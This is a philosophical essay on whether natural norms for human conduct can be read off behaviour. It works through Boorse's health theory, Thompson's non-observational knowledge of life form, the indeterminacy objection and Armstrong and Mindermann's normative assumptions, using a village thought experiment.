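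This structure lets us infer many values from a few, including values that nobody has ever had a chance to act on. But the inference assumes that Miriam chooses suitable means to her ends. If she wanted flu and always picked what she thought was the worst way of getting it, she would also get vaccinated. De Font-Reaulx also leaves open what a helper should do when someone's values rest on false beliefs, such as wanting to smoke because he thinks it is harmless. In the village, we might learn that the woman sells her fish because she trusts money more than her neighbours' memories. That would connect several of her values, but both observers could accept it.

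### Typical function

Boorse's theory of health comes closer to a natural norm, because it concerns how a body works rather than what a person wants. In *Health as a Theoretical Concept* (1977), he defined the normal function of a part or process as its statistically typical contribution, within a reference class, to the individual's survival and reproduction. A reference class is an age group of one sex of a species. The classes matter because producing no sperm is healthy in a boy of six but not in a man of thirty. A part is diseased if its efficiency falls far enough below what is typical for the class, and Boorse accepts that the cutoff is conventional.

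Once we accept the classes and the two goals, counting and measuring can settle who is healthy. Boorse insisted that the result is not a value judgement. On his view, a disease can be good to have, as cowpox was for people who would otherwise have caught smallpox.

Kingma objects in *What is it to be healthy?* (2007) that Boorse needs a reason for using age and sex rather than other classes. If doctors compared heavy drinkers only with other heavy drinkers, a scarred liver might be typical and so count as healthy. Boorse can't exclude this class because its members are unhealthy, since he is trying to define health. Kingma concludes that Boorse has no value-free justification for his choice of classes.

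In *A Second Rebuttal on Health* (2014), Boorse replied that he was analysing the concept that medicine already uses, and doctors do compare patients with others of the same age and sex. Doctors' interests may explain why they use this concept without making its content evaluative. He could add that his definition requires the members of a class to share a functional design, so women of thirty can form a class but drinkers as such cannot. This is a reasonable defence of an account of what doctors mean, but it is less convincing as a way to find a standard from scratch, because someone has to decide whether a scarred liver is a different design or a damaged one.

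Boorse's theory could produce a verdict on the woman with the fish. The observers would compare her with other women her age across the species and ask whether whatever leads her to sell contributes less than is typical to survival and reproduction. If she and her children do as well as most, she counts as healthy. But Foot didn't think that human good consists only of surviving and reproducing. To judge the woman's conduct from her health, the observers would have to assume that conduct is sound when it serves the person's own survival and reproduction. The admirer of Callicles might happily accept that assumption, but Foot's sympathiser would reject it.

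All the assumptions in the table except Boorse's lead to conclusions about what somebody wants or chooses, so they would need a further assumption to show whether anyone is defective.

| Assumption | What the record can then settle | If the assumption is false | Sense of "normative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| People choose better options more often, and their errors are random | What each person wants, with some ambiguity about present and future | Biases that people share look like things they want | Good reasoning |
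| People have the same biases in tasks with known goals as in other tasks | What they want in the other tasks | The observer corrects errors that nobody made | Not deducible from behaviour |
| Each person falls short of the best result by no more than a declared amount | A range of possible wants | The range may exclude what people really want | Good reasoning |
| Choices count unless the person misperceived the options | Which options a person chooses consistently | People who consistently choose badly seem to be doing well | Good reasoning, and what is good for people |
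| People are largely reasonable by the interpreter's lights | Beliefs and wants, where reasonable interpreters agree | The interpreter credits unusual people with his own values | Good reasoning, and often what is good or right |
| Health is typical function within an age group of one sex | Whether a person's parts work normally | Other classes or goals give other verdicts | Not deducible from behaviour; what is good or right, if used to judge conduct |

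## Knowing human nature without observation

Boorse, Davidson and the economists all supplement the behavioural record with what looks like an assumption. Many defenders of natural norms agree that the record is not enough in the human case, but they deny that the missing part has to be assumed. Unlike the diver who studies umbrella jellies, both observers of the village are studying their own life form, and perhaps they already know something about it for that reason.

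### Thompson's camera

Thompson, who accepts that knowledge of jellyfish and of human teeth comes from observation, argues in four steps that some knowledge of the human life form does not:

1. Some of what a person knows about herself does not come from observation. She doesn't learn that she is in pain by watching herself wince. Similarly, a man who gets up from the kitchen table to put his camera away upstairs knows what he is doing before he has done anything that would show it.
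2. Pain, hunger, thought and intentional action can occur only in an individual whose life form includes the capacity for them. A scar can be peculiar to one person, but a capacity for pain can't. Thompson compares long division, which could not break out in someone who knows no method of calculation, whatever he is doing with his pencil.
3. Anyone who thinks can refer to "my life form" without having observed anybody, because thinking is itself something that living things do. When a human being uses the phrase, it refers to the human life form.
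4. So a person in pain can work out by reflection that her life form has the capacity for pain. This is a general truth about human beings, and she did not reach it by observing them.

The man with the camera could be wrong, since he might have forgotten that the house has no second floor, but Thompson needs only the ordinary case, in which the man is right and knows it. Step 2 is easier to doubt. Some animal must have been the first to feel pain, and like Woodcock's mutants it would have had a capacity that its kind did not yet have. Thompson could say that a new life form began with that animal, but then it is less clear what the step excludes.

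Still, the conclusion seems right, and it is enough to refute the claim that people can learn about their own kind only by observing it. But it doesn't yet give the villagers an advantage over an outsider. Thompson says a Martian could discover by observation that human beings feel pain and think. The Martian and the human would know the same fact in different ways, so a good enough record could also establish everything the argument has established so far.

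### From pain to justice

The same reasoning applies to what people do in the village. A man carrying fish to his neighbour knows without observation that he is doing it because her basket is empty, so the human life form includes the capacity to act for a neighbour's sake. The woman knows in the same way that she is selling her catch to keep the money, so the human life form also includes the capacity to act for one's own gain. The observers don't deny either conclusion. They disagree about which of these people is using the human capacity for action well, and knowing what one is doing doesn't settle that.

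Thompson claims only to have provided an opening, "however narrow it may be", for the view that moral knowledge is knowledge of the human form. If people can know some things about their life form without observation, then ethics could concern the human life form without being a branch of biology. He suggests that people's understanding that they ought to be just might be part of how human beings live, much as a man's idea of what he is doing is part of his doing it intentionally. Some individuals would lack this understanding, as some lack teeth.

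Callicles could accept all of this and still claim that human beings know from within that the strong should keep what they can get, and that most people lost this knowledge when their upbringing cast a spell on them. Thompson acknowledges that we can judge which kinds of upbringing are sound only by using our own practical judgements, which each of us must recognise as products of our own upbringing and reflection. When a father teaches his daughter to share, he believes he is helping her to see something true and Callicles believes he is damaging her, but both rely on judgements they acquired through their own upbringing and reflection.

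If moral knowledge resembled knowledge of pain, a Martian should be able to discover from outside that justice belongs to human life. She would see people sharing, keeping and taking things, and hear them reproach one another. But Thompson thinks human beings have no insight into what would count as a reason for a Martian, and presumably she would have no more insight into our reasons. A defender of natural norms could reply that she would work it out eventually. In that case a record of behaviour can identify the norm, and inner knowledge is only a quicker way to learn it. Or he could say that only human beings can know that justice belongs to human life, but this gives up the parallel with pain. Thompson doesn't choose between these replies, though the second fits better with what he says about upbringing.

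Thompson also mentions "twin humans", creatures exactly like us who developed independently on a planet exactly like ours. He says they would have a different life form, just as their language would be different from ours even if the two matched in every respect. The twins would do everything we do, so the example comes close to the pair of species needed to show that a complete record does not identify the norm. But he does not say that different conduct would be sound in each life form, and the same sentences would be correct in two languages that matched in every respect.

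### The indeterminacy objection

Critics of Foot have often cited unflattering research about human beings. The philosopher Elijah Millgram, for instance, points to work suggesting that people value dominant positions in hierarchies too much for any kind of justice. Thompson responds to this type of evidence by comparing humans with the umbrella jelly. Nearly all umbrella jellies starve, get eaten or end up against the rocks, but that doesn't refute the diver's monograph. In Thompson's view, the bloodshed in human history likewise doesn't refute the claim that justice belongs to human life.

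Woodcock argued in 2015 that such replies expose the theory to what he called the indeterminacy objection. If no finding about behaviour can count against "human beings are just", none can count against "human beings keep what they gain". Supporters of rival moralities can each claim to describe the human life form, and the theory gives no way to choose between them. The admirer of Callicles could use every one of Thompson's defences. If told that 199 villagers share, he can answer that natural-historical judgments are not statistical and that he knows his own life form from within.

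The objection is strongest against defenders who want their view completely protected from evidence, and not all of them do. Woodcock quotes Richard Kim, a philosopher sympathetic to naturalism, who warns that moral theorists need ground-level observation to guard against wishful thinking. Observation can rule out some candidates, such as a morality for creatures that never sleep or never have children. But it doesn't rule out either of the rival moralities in the village, because people live by both.

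Moosavi, in *Neo-Aristotelian naturalism as ethical naturalism*, largely accepts Woodcock's point, agreeing that the theory does not by itself defend the traditional virtues or supply any other moral content. On her view, it explains what kind of truths moral truths are, and people have to use ordinary moral argument to find out which moral claims are true. This division is reasonable, but it means that the observers cannot learn from the record or the theory whether the woman is defective.

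### How much the inner view contains

Hacker-Wright thinks that people can get at least a little moral content from what they know about themselves as agents. His *Ethical Naturalism and the Constitution of Agency* (2012) starts, as Thompson does, from the fact that a person who acts intentionally knows what she is doing without observation. To know this, she must think of herself as an agent, someone who acts for reasons.

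The next step uses Thompson's point about vital descriptions. We see a cat lapping milk as feeding itself, and if the milk runs out through a hole in its throat, we see that something has gone wrong. Likewise, a person who thinks of herself as acting must think of agency as normal for human beings, and its loss as a defect. Whatever destroys someone's agency is therefore bad, at least in that respect. Since human bodies are easy to injure, any minimally informed person must accept some general norms against injuring them.

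Hacker-Wright calls this result "proto-justice" because it is much less than a full account of justice. It relies on the empirical fact that people are vulnerable, but he regards it as an interpretation of familiar facts in light of what we already understand about human life, not as a generalisation from cases.

The step from valuing one's own agency to valuing other people's is the hardest to accept. Hacker-Wright concedes that a person need not value other people's agency, and says only that there is always a reason to do so. Callicles would ask why a strong man should care about that reason. Hacker-Wright answers that reasoning well is part of being a good human being, not just a way of getting what one wants, so a man who fails to see this reason is reasoning badly. That may be true, but it is a claim about what is sound in a human being, and Callicles rejects it.

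Even if we accept proto-justice, it settles little about the village of a hundred. It might count against the 5 takers if they take something their victims need in order to live and work. In Foot's example, a stranger who finds us asleep should not think it all right to kill us, or to take the tools we need for the next day's work. Proto-justice doesn't favour the 70 sharers over the 25 keepers unless keeping leaves somebody too hungry to act. The woman who sells her fish seems to meet its requirements.

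According to Moosavi, Lott argues in *Moral Virtue as Knowledge of Human Form* that practically wise people have an understanding of good reasons that science can't supply, and that others come to know this part of the human life form by acquiring virtue.

Moosavi observes that this argument would not persuade a moral sceptic, because Lott assumes that some people are virtuous. The admirer of Callicles isn't a sceptic, and he also thinks that some people see human life clearly. But when asked to name one in the village, he names the woman.

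### Revising everything together

These replies share the idea that people neither have nor need a neutral foundation for their view of human life. They revise their moral judgements and their picture of human beings together. A villager might believe that a grown human being can manage alone, and so think it shameful to accept fish from anyone. After a long illness, she might give up both beliefs at once. Seeing her dependence as an ordinary part of human life rather than a humiliation is already a change in her values, so she hasn't derived a moral conclusion from a neutral fact about illness. Hacker-Wright interprets Foot similarly in *Philippa Foot's Metaethics*, where ethical judgement always reflects people's understanding of themselves as a kind of rational animal.

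Some defenders think this leaves too much unexplained. Jordan (2016), in *Ethical Naturalism and the Justification of Claims about Human Form*, reads Thompson and Hacker-Wright as saying that Foot relied on certain moral norms without giving any grounds for them. Jordan considers this a weakness and proposes a coherentist account instead, in which beliefs are justified by how well they support one another. In a separate reply to Woodcock, Jordan argues that Foot is entitled to use a standard that does not come from typical human behaviour, because she was not trying to establish what human goodness consists of. The two positions are compatible, since Foot's successors could still need to give an explanation that she never attempted.

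Incoherence does count against a view. If the admirer praises the woman for keeping her catch but expects his own neighbours to feed him when he is ill, he needs to explain the difference. He could remove the inconsistency by sharing, but also by expecting nothing from anyone. A coherentist can fairly reply that scientists have no neutral foundation either. But rival scientists can often find an observation that one theory predicts and the other doesn't, whereas the observers of the village already agree about everything anyone there would do.

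### What is left for science

Moosavi argues that the theory can still count as naturalism even if science can't determine what is sound in a human being. Nobody doubts that facts about oaks are natural, even though an oak can be defective and even if our idea of a living thing does not come from observation. If moral judgements evaluate human beings as we evaluate oaks, by their nature as living things, then moral facts are natural too. People could know these facts by practical reasoning instead of scientific methods, which makes the view a form of naturalism without empiricism.

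But Moosavi also criticises her fellow defenders for keeping biology at a distance. Thompson's transcendental argument about life forms, she replies, describes how people ordinarily think, and science sometimes replaces ordinary thinking:

- People commonly expect a moving object to need a continuing push, but in Newton's physics it keeps moving until a force acts on it.
- Chemists once thought that organic compounds contained a vital force. They now define these compounds by their carbon, and can make them from sources that were never alive.

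Biologists might likewise begin with organisms and end with a theory that doesn't need the concept of a life form. On the gene-centred view of evolution associated with Richard Dawkins, organisms are little more than vehicles for genes. Moosavi thinks that more recent research, which gives the development of whole organisms a larger role in evolution, may fit Foot's view better. Whether it does depends on the biology, so philosophers can't settle this in advance.

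This gives observation an important role, though not the one the observers hoped for. If biologists found that even oaks have no life form, that would not show whether the woman should share her fish, but it would cast doubt on the idea that her conduct and an oak's roots are subject to the same kind of standard.

### Putting people's verdicts in the record

Perhaps the observers could collect the inner knowledge by asking people for it. They know that people's judgments of what is "normal" combine what they think is common with what they think is good, so they ask instead whether anything is wrong with the woman. The 199 sharers say yes, but she says no.

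This method works well for pain. If nearly everyone reports pain after burning a hand, a Martian has excellent evidence that human beings feel pain. Each speaker is reporting on himself and is seldom wrong about it. A man who says he felt nothing doesn't contradict the others, because they could all be right about themselves. But the verdicts on the woman conflict, because they are all about the same person. Either she or her 199 neighbours are wrong, and knowing that everyone is sincere doesn't tell us which.

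The number of people who agree on a judgment might still be evidence that it is correct. People often agree about one another's mistakes, as most would about the student who missed the deadline. When many people independently reach the same judgment, the most likely explanation is often that they are right. Human beings might share an ability to judge human conduct, much as they share an ability to judge distances by eye.

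Armstrong and Mindermann take this agreement seriously, but they also point out that such judgements vary between Americans and Indians, between individuals, and with the wording of the question. People also change their minds. For example, the philosopher Philippa Foot changed her position on whether moral judgements necessarily give people reasons to act, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018, revised August 2026).

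Variation does not refute natural norms. A defender can say that some people judge badly, as some people see badly, or accept that human nature has a history. *Changing Our Nature* (2023) takes the second approach, arguing that Aristotelian naturalism can combine a strong form of objectivity with the view that ethical values are thoroughly historical. But if disagreement about a norm isn't decisive, neither is agreement. The 199 villagers' verdicts are far from independent because they learned to judge from the same few families, and Callicles would also have predicted their agreement.

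The observers could try to improve the data by counting only the verdicts of people who are calm, well informed and willing to listen to arguments. Both might accept those conditions, because anger and ignorance cause mistakes on all sorts of subjects. But they would disagree about upbringing again, because the admirer thinks constant reproaches for keeping things have ruined the villagers' judgement.

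Whichever verdicts the observers count, their record that 199 people say something is wrong with her would be true even if nothing were wrong with her. To conclude that something is wrong with her, they must also assume that these villagers are good judges of human conduct. On Foot's view, judging conduct well is part of being a sound human being. The observers are therefore assuming a claim about a natural norm, which is the kind of claim they were collecting verdicts to establish.

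### An assumption or a piece of knowledge

Thompson works in a very different field from Armstrong and Mindermann, who proved the theorem, but all three think that people who interpret human conduct rely on something they did not learn by watching it. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption, using "normative" in the first of the three senses, to mean only that nobody can deduce it from behaviour. A person can still know something that is an assumption in this sense.

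In the example of the two coins on the scale, someone who saw both coins come out of the same mould may know that they weigh the same, even though the joint weighings don't show it. Someone who has only the readings would have to assume it. Similarly, a defender of natural norms can accept that no neutral record identifies the norm for human beings, but hold that human beings know the missing premise.

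The real disagreement is over whether anyone knows human nature without observation. The person who saw the coins made can show a doubter the mould, but Foot's sympathiser can only give the admirer reasons, such as what it is like to go hungry while a neighbour has a full basket. If the admirer is persuaded, the sympathiser will say he has learned something, while a stricter follower of Callicles will say the villagers have swayed him too.

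Failing to convince an opponent doesn't show that one lacks knowledge. The man on his way upstairs knows that he is putting his camera away, even if a suspicious guest thinks he is hiding it. But nobody who contradicts him claims to know his intention from within. In the village, two people claim inner knowledge of the same human life form and contradict each other, and neither is likely to find out by introspection who is right. Hacker-Wright quotes a remark by the philosopher John McDowell that explains why: any upbringing that teaches people to act on reasons, not only one that makes them virtuous, will seem to them to have opened their eyes.
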